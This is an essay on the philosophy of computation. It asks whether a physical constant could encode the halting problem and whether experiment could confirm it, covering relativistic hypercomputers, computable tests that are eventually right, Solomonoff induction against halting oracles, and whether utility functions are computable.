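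The main support for the bold form is that the equations of known theories seem to be computable wherever anyone can test them. Lloyd observes that finitely many bits appear to approximate continuous quantities well enough for all the known laws. Where the approximation fails, as at the centre of a black hole, physicists expect the laws to fail too.

Piccinini's example of an object whose movement turns one uncomputable position into another does not refute this bold form because, as Copeland and Shagrir point out, a simulation only has to be approximate. To add two uncomputable numbers to within one hundredth, a program needs each of them to within less than one two-hundredth, and it doesn't matter where the approximations come from.

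The bold form can be read in two ways, and the difference matters for constants. If α were equal to K, then for each degree of accuracy there would be a program with enough digits of α stored in it to simulate any given experiment. The bold form would therefore be true if it allows a different program for each degree of accuracy, but false if one program must work for all of them. It must be read the second way if it is to entail the modest form, because a computer connected to an instrument that measures α could determine whether any given program halts, which would violate the modest form.

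The modest form has the support that nobody has ever built a device which computes something a Turing machine cannot. The most interesting challenge to it comes from general relativity. Some of the spacetimes that the theory permits have room for an endless computation within what is, for another observer, a finite time. Copeland and Shagrir describe a machine that would use this to solve the halting problem:

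1. An observer writes down 0, for "never halts", and sends a program to a partner computer.
2. The partner runs the program and sends back a signal only if it halts.
3. If the signal arrives, the observer changes the 0 to 1.
4. After an hour of the observer's time, the partner has had endless time, and the answer is correct.

A technician with such a machine could work through the list of programs and measure K to any accuracy. The simulation argument would not apply, because the technician's hour includes infinitely many computational steps, and no program can calculate their outcome. Geroch and Hartle do not consider this possibility when they suggest that every measurable number in the familiar theories is computable.

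István Németi and his colleagues have proposed building the machine around a huge, slowly rotating black hole. The proposal faces serious objections. The signal might gain so much energy that it destroys the observer, and an endless computation may need unlimited memory, and therefore unlimited matter and energy. Németi and others have suggested solutions to both problems, but the matter remains controversial. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that all three forms of the thesis are open empirical hypotheses. The relativistic machine is probably the best reason to doubt that every measurable number in our present theories is computable, but it relies on general relativity being exactly right under conditions where many physicists expect it to fail.

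### Undecidability and a simulated universe

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from undecidability, claiming to show that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. They represent the final theory of physics as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They take these statements to include physical facts, such as the detailed state of a particular black hole, and they cite the spectral gap as evidence that undecidability occurs in physics. They argue that a simulation would have to leave such facts out because it would be an algorithm.

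Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that this confuses proving facts about a process with carrying out the process. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die under a few simple rules. No program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, but any computer can run the game, because each step depends only on the one before. Redden wrote his comment as a personal project, but the objection seems decisive, and Myrvold's remarks about routine uncomputability lead to the same conclusion. The spectral-gap theorem concerns a family of infinite materials and does not prevent a program from simulating any finite piece of one.

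Redden goes too far when he says that the Church-Turing thesis is why nobody has shown a device more powerful than a Turing machine to be physically possible. The original thesis has no such consequence, and the physical thesis is the point in dispute. He is more convincing when he says that a case against simulation would need evidence of a physical process that depends on the answer to an undecidable question.

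A constant of nature equal to K would be evidence of that kind. No single program could simulate every experiment to arbitrary accuracy. But this would not rule out that our universe is a simulation, because a program that stored enough digits of K could reproduce any finite series of measurements.

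## Could experiment confirm that a constant encodes the halting problem?

Physicists will only ever have finitely many digits of a constant, and a program can print any finite list of digits, so some computable number will always fit the measurements. In the 2006 preprint *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, Leshem attributes to the physicist David Deutsch the view that looking for experimental evidence of an uncomputable number is therefore hopeless.

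This is true, but it also applies to uncontroversial numbers such as π. The readings from the technician's metal disk never rule out every other value, and physicists accept that the ratio is π because a theory they have other reasons to believe implies it.

Deutsch's paper is more hopeful than Leshem's summary of it. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed as a principle of physics that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He conceded that no experiment could directly verify a counterexample, since that would require excluding infinitely many programs. But he thought physicists could refute the principle indirectly, by finding a theory that contradicts it and survives experimental testing. His example is a theory which implies that some device can determine, within a fixed time, whether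 any given program halts. Physicists could test this theory by running all programs side by side on an ordinary computer and listing them as they halt. If the device had classified any listed program as running forever, the theory would be wrong.

However, Deutsch's test can catch only one kind of error. If the device classified a program as halting when it runs forever, the computer's list would never contradict that.

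### A test that is eventually right

Leshem accepts that no finite record can settle the question and asks for something weaker. Suppose that the measurements go on forever, and that after each new digit a program prints "yes" or "no" to the hypothesis that the digits come from one particular sequence. The program may change its answer only finitely often, and its final answer must be "yes" if the digits match the sequence forever and "no" if they differ from it anywhere. Nobody has to know that the last change has happened. This is like computability in the limit, with the measurements as input. Leshem thinks it resembles how scientists treat theories, which they accept as long as no experiment has refuted them.

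The idea comes from Thomas Cover, who in 1973 asked whether repeated noisy measurements could reveal that a quantity is rational. Every margin of error contains both fractions and irrational numbers, so no amount of data is conclusive. But one can put all fractions in a list and print "yes" whenever one of the first few lies within the current margin, lengthening the list much more slowly than the margin shrinks. If the quantity is a fraction, the verdict eventually stays at "yes". If it is irrational, the verdict eventually stays at "no", except for a set of irrational numbers with total length zero. According to Leshem, Cover wanted to test simple formulas that people had proposed for physical constants. One of these was Lenz's 1951 suggestion that the proton is 6π⁵ times as heavy as the electron. (6π⁵ is about 1836.12, and the measured ratio is about 1836.15.)

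A program can meet Leshem's standard for a computable sequence by calculating each digit, comparing it with the reading, and printing "yes" until there is a mismatch and "no" forever after. Leshem proved that no program can meet it for an uncomputable sequence.

### Why no program can meet the standard

The hypothesis to test is that a constant equals the halting number K, whose base-3 digits record which programs halt. If the constant had no base-3 expansion using only 0s and 1s, finitely many readings would show this. The difficult alternatives are therefore constants whose digits form a different sequence of 0s and 1s. Suppose a program F meets the standard for the digits of K.

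1. When F receives the digits of K, it prints "yes" at every stage from some stage N onwards.
2. Call a finite string acceptable if F prints "yes" at every stage from N to the end of the string. (Strings shorter than N are all acceptable.) A program can check this by running F on each beginning of the string. Every beginning of an acceptable string is also acceptable.
3. The digits of K form an infinite sequence whose beginnings are all acceptable. No other infinite sequence has this property, because F would then print "yes" forever about a false sequence.
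4. Let p be a wrong string, meaning one that differs from the digits of K somewhere. Only finitely many acceptable strings begin with p. If there were infinitely many, then infinitely many of them would have the same next digit. Add that digit to p, and choose the digit after it in the same way, and so on. The result is an infinite sequence that begins with p and whose beginnings are all acceptable, which contradicts step 3.
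5. A program can therefore find the first k digits of K. It lists the acceptable strings of length k, then those of length k + 1, and so on, until all the strings on its list begin with the same k digits. This must happen, because there are at most 2ᵏ − 1 wrong strings of length k, and each of them has no acceptable extensions beyond some length. The digits of K are always acceptable, so the k digits that remain are the right ones.

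K would then be computable, but it is not, so there is no such F. The program in step 5 has to contain the number N. Possibly nobody knows N, but computability only requires that the program exist. Step 4 is a compactness argument, which works because only finitely many digits can come next at each place.

Leshem's own proof has a gap because it relies on the false lemma that F prints "yes" for only finitely many strings with a given wrong beginning. Suppose the hypothesis is that every digit is 0. Let F print "yes" for strings of 0s and for every string that consists of a 1, any number of 0s and a final 1. An infinite sequence that begins with 1 then gets at most one "yes", so F meets the standard, but it prints "yes" for infinitely many strings that begin with 1. The proof above avoids the problem by requiring "yes" at every stage from N onwards.

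Kelly and Schulte (1995) had already published a sound proof of a stronger result in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*. They only require the program to settle on "yes" exactly when the hypothesis is true, so if the hypothesis is false, the program may switch between "yes" and "no" forever. Even this is impossible for K, and the five steps above show why, since they don't depend on F settling on "no".

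### Which errors come to light

A technician who reads a 0 for a program that halts can discover the error by running the program. If the technician reads a 1 for a program that runs forever, the error may never be discovered unless someone proves that the program never halts. In the example with five programs, the reading of 0.3712 implied that there is no odd perfect number, so finding one would show that the constant is not K. If the reading were 0.3749 and there were no odd perfect number, searching for one would never reveal the mistake.

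Kelly and Schulte show that a program can still deal with both kinds of error in a weak sense. It can settle on "no" exactly when the hypothesis is false. One way to do this is to run all the programs side by side as the digits come in:

- If a program with digit 0 halts, print "no" forever.
- Otherwise, find the first program on the list that has digit 1 and has not yet halted. Print "no" while waiting for it. When it halts, print "yes" once and move on to the next such program.

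If the constant has a 1 where it should have a 0, the method eventually waits forever for a program that never halts, unless a wrong 0 has already shown that the constant is wrong. If all the digits are right, every wait ends, so the method prints "yes" infinitely often. But it also prints "no" infinitely often, during waits whose length no computable function can bound. So however long the method has printed only "no", an observer cannot tell whether the constant is wrong or the next program is slow to halt.

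The table compares this hypothesis with the hypothesis that a constant has some particular computable value.

| Can a program do this? | Computable value | K |
|---|---|---|
| Announce once and for all that the hypothesis is true | No | No |
| Announce once and for all that it is false, whenever it is | Yes | No |
| Settle on "yes" exactly when it is true | Yes | No |
| Settle on "no" exactly when it is false | Yes | Yes |

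The first row is the problem of induction. Kelly and Schulte trace it to Sextus Empiricus, who argued that observers can never examine all the cases a general claim covers. An uncomputable constant differs in the second and third rows.

Leshem also proves a positive result. Physicists take independent noisy measurements of a quantity and want to know whether it is a whole number n such that the nth program halts. A program can average the readings, check whether the average is close enough to a whole number, and print "yes" only if the corresponding program has halted by then. With probability one, its answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct. The set of halting programs is still uncomputable, but the answer here depends on whether a single program halts, whereas K depends on whether each of infinitely many programs halts.

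Leshem concludes from the negative theorem that anyone who accepts uncomputable physical processes must revise Karl Popper's idea that scientific theories should be falsifiable. This seems too strong. Popper required that some possible observation contradict the theory, and a digit 0 for a program known to halt would contradict the claim that the constant is K. The two-part method above even ends up rejecting every false constant. No program can do this and also give a verdict that settles when the hypothesis is true, which Leshem's definition of "falsifiable" requires.

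### Reporting the number of steps

The theorem depends on each reading having only finitely many possible values. Kelly and Schulte prove that if a reading can be any whole number, a theory's predictions can be uncomputable even though a program can refute the theory with certainty, meaning that if the theory is false, the program eventually reports this and never retracts it. Their construction is elaborate, and its predictions are much harder to derive than the answers to the halting problem, but a simpler case shows how this is possible.

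Imagine a device that reports, for each program, the exact number of steps it takes to halt, or 0 if it runs forever. No program can predict all these reports, but a program can check them. If the device reports 5,000 steps, the checker runs the program for 5,000 steps. If the device reports 0, the checker keeps running the program and reports an error if it ever halts. The checker therefore finds every mistake after a finite time, though possibly a very long one. Kelly and Schulte prove that such delays are unavoidable when a theory's predictions are uncomputable. Any computable test that rejects such a theory as soon as the data contradict it will also reject it permanently when it is true.

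The argument in step 5 fails for this device because the first report alone can be wrong in infinitely many ways, and the search never eliminates them all.

A constant cannot do the same, even with the numbers of steps written into its digits. Suppose that each program that halts contributes one 1 for every step it takes, followed by a 0, while a program that runs forever contributes only a 0. A false constant could have digits that, on reaching a program that runs forever, are 1s without end. The technician can never refute it, because the digits read so far are always consistent with the program halting later. The theorem still applies to constants, however the answers are encoded.

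### Degrees of belief

Scientists also could not confirm that a constant is K by gradually becoming more confident of it, according to a result the researcher Vanessa Kosoy stated in an online discussion. If a function is uncomputable, no sequence of computable tests can make an observer's degree of belief that a device computes it converge to 1 when the device does and to 0 when it does not. Kelly and Schulte's work explains why. If there were such a sequence, a program could print "yes" whenever the degree of belief was above one half and "no" otherwise, and its answer would eventually become correct and stay correct.

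Kosoy drew a much broader conclusion. Our brains are not machines that can solve the halting problem, so we can never fully test the theory that the world contains such machines. Since we know the world only through our minds, she argued, it contains only computable processes from our point of view. Another participant asked what she would think if shops on every corner sold boxes that solved the halting problem and never seemed to be wrong. She replied that a reasoner should use the boxes, but could treat them by means of computable hypotheses about how their output relates to other observations. (She mentioned Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that uses only computable hypotheses, as a simple model of such reasoning.)

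One of her opponents imagined a machine that performs each step of a computation in half the time of the previous one, so that even an endless run is over in a second. People could test it on only finitely many programs, but the opponent thought it would be reasonable to believe that the machine worked if the cleverest scientists could not devise a test that it failed. A sceptic could suppose that it errs only in cases too hard for people to check, but could suppose the same about an ordinary computer. If a program compares two whole numbers, for example, nobody could test it on every pair that would fit in the computer's memory.

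Kosoy answered that the imaginary machine differs in principle from an ordinary computer. For an ordinary computer, some sequence of tests would make our confidence converge to the truth, even if we never completed it, but no such sequence exists for the imaginary machine.

Another opponent argued that if the universe were not computable, people would notice because computable theories would fail. Kosoy replied that they would notice only that they had no complete, deterministic theory. If a theory gives only probabilities, as quantum mechanics does, outcomes that look random could follow an uncomputable pattern.

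She is right about the theorem, but it doesn't rule out evidence that favours K over computable alternatives. The theorem is about telling K apart from all other sequences at once, and one can do much better against any particular rival. Suppose a sceptic proposes that the constant is not K but a similar number, in which a program's digit is 1 only if the program halts within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. This number is computable, and its definition is hardly longer than K's. Its digits also match K's for every program that anyone has ever run until it halted. But a program that counts to 10¹⁰¹ and stops has the digit 1 in K, since we know without running it that it halts, and 0 in the rival. A technician who could measure that digit would know which of the two to reject.

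The halting theorem extends this to every computable rival. For any program that predicts the constant's digits, we can construct a program D that computes the prediction about D and then does the opposite. Once the predictor has printed that prediction, we know what D does, and so we know a digit of K that the predictor gets wrong. The digit may be too far along to reach in practice, since a thousand-bit program could be around number 10³⁰¹ on a list ordered by length, but a technician can reach it in the idealised sense of "measurable".

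So Deutsch's objection, as Leshem reports it, is weaker than it looks. Some computable number always fits the measurements made so far, but if the constant is K, later measurements can refute any such number named in advance, at a digit both sides can identify.

### Non-standard answers

Even a constant that passed every check of this kind might not be K. Kosoy's example involves non-standard models. A model of a set of axioms is a mathematical structure in which all of them are true. If the ZFC axioms are consistent, some of their models contain extra "whole numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. To see why, suppose we add a symbol c and the infinitely many assumptions that c is a whole number larger than 0, larger than 1, larger than 2 and so on. A proof that these assumptions contradict ZFC could use only finitely many of them, and a large enough ordinary number satisfies any finite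 selection, so ZFC cannot exclude the extra numbers.

In such a model, a program that really runs forever may "halt" after a non-standard number of steps. A constant's digits could match this model's answers to the halting problem. The only errors would be 1s for programs that never halt, and ZFC could not prove any of those 1s wrong.

Kosoy's opponent thought this would be easier to detect with the imaginary machine, because people could ask it how many steps the program took. An ordinary computer could in principle run the program for that many steps and find that it had not halted. Kosoy replied that a non-standard number would not fit into any finite storage. People could examine some of its digits, but these would look normal, and the number would always be larger than any particular known number they compared it with. The endless row of 1s in the previous example has the same effect.

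Her opponent also pointed out that non-standard models are uncomputable, so a sceptic who appeals to them has already given up the claim that the device is computable. This seems to be the most important point in the exchange. One testable hypothesis is that the constant's digits never conflict with anything ZFC proves about which programs halt. Any constant that satisfies it is uncomputable, because a program that predicted its digits would get D wrong, and ZFC could prove that it had. Yet a program can test the hypothesis by searching through all proofs, printing "yes" until it finds one that conflicts with the readings and "no" forever afterwards, which meets Leshem's standard. Experiment could therefore support the claim that a constant is uncomputable in this way, even though no computable test can settle whether it is K.

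Kosoy accepted that we might gradually become confident that something is a hypercomputer (a device that does what no Turing machine can) without ever knowing which hypercomputer it is. But she thought that fairly simple rival hypotheses would remain plausible for an uncomputably long time. She also noted that the checking procedure is itself a computable description of what we would know, so a reasoner could express that knowledge without uncomputable hypotheses.

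### What a theory adds

In 1958 the logician Martin Davis asked how we could rule out someone, perhaps an extraterrestrial visitor, one day giving us a device that computes an uncomputable function. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) argues that advances in physics have made it necessary to take the question seriously and ask how one would test a claim to have such a device. *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* imagines the device as a black box, with only its inputs and outputs visible, and concludes that verifying it reduces to the unsolved problem of induction. The theorem suggests that verification is even harder than that, because observers testing a black box that computes a known computable function at least have a method that is eventually right.

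If a theory predicts the constant, however, we have more to go on than measurements. Deutsch mentions a possible constant containing a table of undecidable truths, and calls it a fallacy to say that we could never know this because we could not check the table. He argues that we trust calculators because we believe the physical theory engineers used to design them, not because we have checked their answers, which only compares one machine with another. *Hypercomputation* argues the same about a natural process that produces the digits of an uncomputable number. If our best physical theory predicted those digits, we would have as much reason to believe in them as we have to believe that a real computer behaves like an ideal one. Checking them could not make us more confident, because we can't trust a check more than we trust the theory of the equipment that performs it.

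A participant in the online discussion *Can somebody explain this to me?* disagrees, citing a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor. When a mathematician noticed that the chip gave strange results for some divisions, the natural conclusion was that the fault lay in the chip, not in long division. On this view, we mainly trust an algorithm we can follow in our heads, and trust the chip only to the extent that it carries out the algorithm. An uncomputable answer has no such algorithm behind it. If an observer near a black hole receives no signal from a partner computer, the program may have run forever, or the signal may have been lost.

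Deutsch's account of calculators leaves out that people can repeat a division by a different method, which is how they found the Pentium flaw. We can check many digits of K in a similar way, but not a false 1 that nobody can prove false. For such a digit, we would have to rely on the theory alone.

How much the theory could support depends on a condition that Deutsch mentions in passing. It would have to make other predictions, and its claim about the uncomputable device would have to be hard to separate from the rest. Suppose that someone added to quantum electrodynamics an equation which implies that the fine-structure constant is c + K/10¹², for some computable number c. Physicists could remove the equation and go back to measuring the constant without losing any other prediction, so the other successes of quantum electrodynamics would be no evidence for the equation. But if the equation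 followed from principles that also correctly predicted the masses of the particles, physicists could not remove K without giving up those predictions or finding another explanation for them, and the measured masses would also be evidence for digits that nobody could check.

### Predictions that never become routine

Geroch and Hartle ask what it would be like to use such a theory, given that each new level of accuracy requires new ideas. A prediction to within 1% might take a new method, and one to within 0.1% would take still more. For K, each tenfold improvement in accuracy requires determining whether about two more programs halt. Geroch and Hartle consider this inconvenient but not disastrous, because the theory still makes definite predictions that physicists can test to any accuracy.

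This is consistent with Leshem's theorem, which only excludes a single program that makes the comparison at every level of accuracy.

But Geroch and Hartle seem too confident that new ideas will keep coming. Shipman's argument implies that ZFC leaves some digits of K unsettled. Physicists could adopt new axioms to settle them, but they might choose false ones. And if Kosoy is right that human thought is computable, the collective work of physicists, including their flashes of inspiration, amounts to one long computable test, so the theorem applies to it. None of this would affect the few digits that physicists could measure with today's instruments.

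Geroch and Hartle also ask whether physicists should reject a theory merely because no algorithm can extract its predictions. They point out that physicists learned to value features such as simplicity and elegance through experience with particular theories, not from general arguments. They expect physicists to decide in the same way whether a good theory must come with an algorithm.

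## What can a reasoner limited to computation do with such a constant?

A reasoner that can only follow a program could use measured digits of a constant equal to K, predict digits that nobody has measured yet, or come to believe that the constant encodes the halting problem.

Using the digits is the easiest part. For example, a program searching for an odd perfect number only needs an instruction to look up K's digit for that search and stop if the digit is 0. But whoever writes the program needs a reason to trust the digit, which raises the questions of prediction and belief.

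### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed an idealised method of prediction in 1964. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains it for a sequence of 0s and 1s that arrive one at a time. A hypothesis is a program that calculates, for any finite string x, the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. For example, the fair-coin hypothesis gives every string of n digits the probability 2⁻ⁿ. Solomonoff's method gives each such hypothesis μᵢ a positive weight wᵢ, with more weight for shorter programs and a total of at most 1. It then gives the string x the probability

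ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x).

The predicted probability that the next digit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Suppose the only hypotheses were a fair coin and "always 1", each with weight ½. Three 1s in a row have probability 1/8 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. After seeing them, the method gives "always 1" eight times the weight of the coin and predicts another 1 with probability 17/18.

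We can score a predictor by its logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the digit that actually came. A probability of ½ costs one bit, and a probability of 1 costs nothing. Over a whole string x, the losses add up to −log₂ ξ(x). Since ξ(x) is a sum that includes wᵢμᵢ(x), it can't be smaller than that term, and so

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ.

The method therefore loses at most −log₂ wᵢ bits more than any computable predictor i, and this bound is fixed for each predictor. In the example with two hypotheses, it loses at most one bit more than the better one.

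Sterkenburg distinguishes this bound on the loss from a second guarantee, that the method's predictions converge to the true probabilities if a computable process generates the sequence. The second guarantee requires an assumption about nature, whereas the bound holds for every sequence, including the digits of K.

### A hypothesis with no weight

The method's hypotheses do not include "this constant is K". That hypothesis would give K's digits probability 1, and a program that calculated those probabilities would compute K, which no program can do. The hypothesis therefore starts with zero weight, and no amount of data can raise it.

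Some people regard this as a reductio of the method. In *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005), aliens tell us that some laws of physics are uncomputable and offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem. Our scientists test a free sample in every way they can and find no errors, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the purchase. It uses a Solomonoff-type prior, so it concludes that such boxes are impossible and that the sample's correct answers were luck. Dai concludes that the method doesn't fully capture our intuitive idea of induction.

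Adding more powerful hypotheses still leaves some devices with zero weight. If we allow programs that consult a halting oracle, the method gives zero weight to a device that solves the halting problem for those programs. Dai also considered weighting objects by the length of their shortest description in set theory, but then a device that decides every statement of set theory has zero weight.

*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* generalises the difficulty with a version of Berry's paradox. Take any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, and let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below some extremely small value that is easy to write down. This is a short description of x, so a prior that favours what is easy to describe should give x a higher probability than P does. One reader objected that the description shouldn't count because it can't be used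 to compute x. The reply was that we can't rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device to find x. If that is right, every prior we can define leaves out something we can describe, and giving halting oracles zero weight is not a defect specific to Solomonoff's prior.

Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, asked instead how well anyone could test the aliens' box. He suggested that the aliens might know a fast algorithm for all problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a proof of limited length. A box with this algorithm could determine whether a program halts whenever there is a reasonably short proof either way, and these are the cases we could check. The box might therefore pass all our tests even if it were an ordinary computer.

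The most important reply is that Solomonoff's hypotheses needn't describe possible worlds. In the discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they include every computable way of making predictions. If human thought is computable, the mixture includes the reasoning of a physicist who believes in uncomputable laws. Sterkenburg cites a similar remark by the statistician Mark Schervish, who saw no reason why the computability limits on statisticians should also apply to nature.

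A comment in *Polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, uses the bound on the loss to defend the method against the black-box objection. Someone on the forum made the same argument about the fine-structure constant, saying that even knowing it was a halting oracle could not help you win a prediction contest against Solomonoff induction.

### The prediction contest

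For K, the claim is true and even understated, because the number of programs that halt is enough to recover all their digits. For the first 1,024 programs on the list, one of Solomonoff's hypotheses is a short program that contains the correct count and uses it to predict every digit. Specifying the count takes about ten bits, so this hypothesis has a weight of roughly 2⁻¹⁰ times a fixed factor for the rest of its text. By the bound, the method's total loss is about ten bits plus a fixed overhead, whereas a fair-coin predictor's loss is 1,024 bits. Doubling the list adds only about one bit. Even if the method had to guess each digit instead of giving probabilities, it would make few mistakes, since every wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss.

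A lemma Barzdins proved in 1968 confirms the logarithm and shows how much worse computable predictors do. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states it for any set of whole numbers that a program can list, such as the numbers assigned to programs that halt. Such a set defines a sequence with a 1 for each number in the set and a 0 for each number outside it.

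1. Given n, at most log₂ n + c bits are enough to describe the first n digits, where c depends only on the set.
2. For some of these sets, any description that a computer can unpack within a computable time limit needs at least a fixed fraction of n bits. The fraction depends on the time limit, but it is never zero.

The digits of K also have the second property if the programs are listed by length in an ordinary programming language, because asking whether a number is in such a set amounts to asking whether some program halts. A computable predictor with a small total loss would give a short description of the digits that a computer could unpack within a computable time. So every computable predictor's loss on K grows at least in proportion to n, even if the person using it knows that the constant is K, while Solomonoff's grows roughly as log₂ n.

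A reasoner that isn't given n may need more bits. Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*, proved that for some sets the known upper bound of about 2 log₂ n can't be improved. But this bound includes the bits that specify where the string ends, and a predictor that reads the digits in order doesn't need most of those.

Omega's bits are incompressible, so the method's total loss on the first n of them is at least n minus a fixed amount. A fair-coin predictor loses exactly n, so the method can beat it by at most that amount. Someone who knows that the constant is Omega can do better on the bits that mathematicians have already worked out, such as the 64 known for one particular machine, but beyond those bits the knowledge gives a computable predictor no lasting advantage.

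A participant in the discussion *Does Solomonoff always win* pointed out that a person with a halting oracle could calculate every bit of Omega, while Solomonoff's method would keep treating the bits as random. This is true if only the person sees the oracle's answers, but then the person is no longer a computable opponent and the bound doesn't apply. If both sides see the answers, the mixture includes programs that use them to calculate Omega's bits, and the bound applies again. The method can therefore use a halting oracle without any hypothesis that predicts the oracle's answers.

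The overhead matters more than the forum's claim implies. If a program that contains the definition of K, and predicts as well as it can by running other programs, has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, then the bound implies that Solomonoff's method will lose to it by at most 500 bits in total. But the best measurement of the fine-structure constant would yield at most nineteen digits of K, and guessing those at random would lose only nineteen bits. So the bound does not rule out that having the definition of K is a real advantage over any number of digits physicists could realistically measure.

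### Adding the belief by hand

One can give weight to the hypothesis that the constant is K by assigning it half of the prior and leaving the other half to Solomonoff's mixture. If the first n digits match K, the odds in favour of K are 1 to ξ(x), where x is the string of those digits. Solomonoff's total loss is about log₂ n plus an overhead, so ξ(x) is at least roughly 1/n times a fixed factor. The odds therefore grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of digits, because computable hypotheses in the mixture continue to fit them. For Omega, ξ(x) is about 2⁻ⁿ, so each further correct bit roughly doubles the odds.

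The zero weight in Dai's story therefore comes from the choice of prior, and a different prior would allow the belief to grow. But a reasoner limited to computation could not reliably update this way, because it would have to know whether each new digit was correct. The same obstacle rules out a computable test that is eventually right about K.

Dai's fraud-prevention system also concludes that the box will stop guessing correctly, which Solomonoff's method does not support. If the box answers questions about programs in the order of the list, the method soon predicts that nearly all of the box's answers will be correct. The system could still deny that the box is a halting oracle.

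### An ideal that no program can carry out

Solomonoff induction wins the contest over K partly because it is uncomputable. Sterkenburg gives a short proof based on an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose some program P could predict the next digit and eventually do well on every computable sequence. We can construct a sequence by running P at each step and choosing a digit to which P gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because P is, so another program can predict it perfectly, but P loses at least one bit on every digit.

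Sterkenburg thinks this undermines the claim that the method is optimal. The bound compares the method with computable predictors on the grounds that only those are available to us, but the method isn't computable, so by that standard it isn't available either.

If we allow uncomputable predictors, it is unclear why we should allow Solomonoff's and exclude others. Abram Demski observed in the 2009 discussion that some uncomputable distributions do better, although Solomonoff's has the advantage of being computable in the limit. But K is also computable in the limit, so a predictor with K built in would meet the same condition, and it would lose nothing on K while Solomonoff's losses kept growing. If we allow only the narrower class of distributions that a program can approach from below, Solomonoff's method in its later form is optimal among them up to a constant. However, this is a different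 argument from the simple one that nobody can do better because people can only compute.

If we exclude uncomputable predictors, we have to replace Solomonoff's method with a program that approximates it within some computable time limit. Barzdins's lemma applies to this program too, so its loss on K also grows in proportion to n. Knowing the constant could then help a rival that had more computing time or could start running the listed programs at once.

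### Better decisions without better predictions

Low logarithmic loss doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Does Solomonoff always win* describes a game in which a player guesses each bit of a sequence, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. If each bit is the opposite of the one Solomonoff's method considers more likely, the method loses every round. The winnings of a player who always guesses 0 and a player who always guesses 1 add up to zero, so at any time at least one of them hasn't lost money overall.

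This sequence is designed to defeat the method, and a similar sequence can defeat any deterministic player. The method's probabilities approach one half so quickly that its logarithmic loss exceeds a fair coin's by only a fixed amount. If it chose its calls at random according to those probabilities, its expected losses in dollars would also stay below a fixed limit, which is about seven dollars when the fair-coin hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,024.

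Dai's more interesting suggestion is that a person can reason with numbers they can name but not calculate. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states can run. BB(n) grows faster than any computable function. Suppose someone believes that the next digit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101) dollars. The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100) dollars, which is more than one dollar because a machine with one more state can always run longer. The person should therefore prefer this bet to a certain dollar, even though nobody can work out either number.

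This example alone doesn't require an uncomputable hypothesis, because BB(100) is a single number and some program prints it. Dai's next example therefore uses infinitely many such numbers. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round, a player bets either on 0, which pays 1 if the digit is 0 and nothing otherwise, or on 1, which always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

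A person who knows the rule can prove that always betting on 1 is better than any other computable strategy, apart perhaps from the first few rounds. Solomonoff's method bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. After a run of BB(2ⁿ) ones, it gives 0 at least that much probability in some easily described rounds, such as round 2 × BB(2ⁿ), so it bets on 0 there and gives up 2⁻¹⁰⁰ each time. The next zero comes so late that, for large n, describing its position takes more than 100 bits, and the method misses it. Dai concludes that its total winnings fall behind the person's without limit.

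The wins here come from the payoffs rather than better forecasts, since the method still never loses more than a fixed number of bits to any computable predictor. The person also starts with an advantage, because they know the rule and the method does not. But the argument that the method is at least as good as any computable agent was supposed to cover agents who know the rule.

Demski suggested treating such a person's beliefs as incompletely specified probabilities, about which logic can prove only some facts. He found it hard to see how such probabilities could guide action if the person never knew a specific expected payoff. Dai answered that comparing two options requires only a proof that one has the higher expected payoff, which may be possible even if neither payoff is computable. He acknowledged that some pairs would have no such proof in either direction. Choosing between those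 would require a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which Dai did not have.

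## Does observing a person's choices make their preferences computable?

An observer could find out which of Dai's bets a person prefers by offering both and seeing which one the person chooses, even if nobody could calculate either payoff. A commenter on LessWrong argued that preferences must be computable because observers can find them this way. Another replied with the example of the halting problem encoded in the fine-structure constant.

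### The argument and the replies

A utility function assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. *Does the Utility Function Halt?* imagines a program for the correct utility function, which reads a description of a universe and prints how desirable that universe is. The discussion then asks whether one could give this program the state of a computer running another program. If a universe in which that other program halts is better than one in which it wastes energy in an endless loop, computing the utility function would seem to require solving the halting problem.

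Several participants said that whether preferences are computable depends on the utility function. A function that assigns 42 to every universe is easy to compute. If there are finitely many possible universes, a lookup table can compute any utility function. If there are infinitely many, some utility functions are uncomputable. For example, if the universes are numbered, a utility function could assign $1 to universe n when n describes a Turing machine that halts, and $0 when it describes one that doesn't.

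One commenter objected that a utility function is not a program, so one can ask whether it is computable but not whether it halts. The commenter thought it must be computable, since one can find it by putting the agent into various universes at random and seeing what happens.

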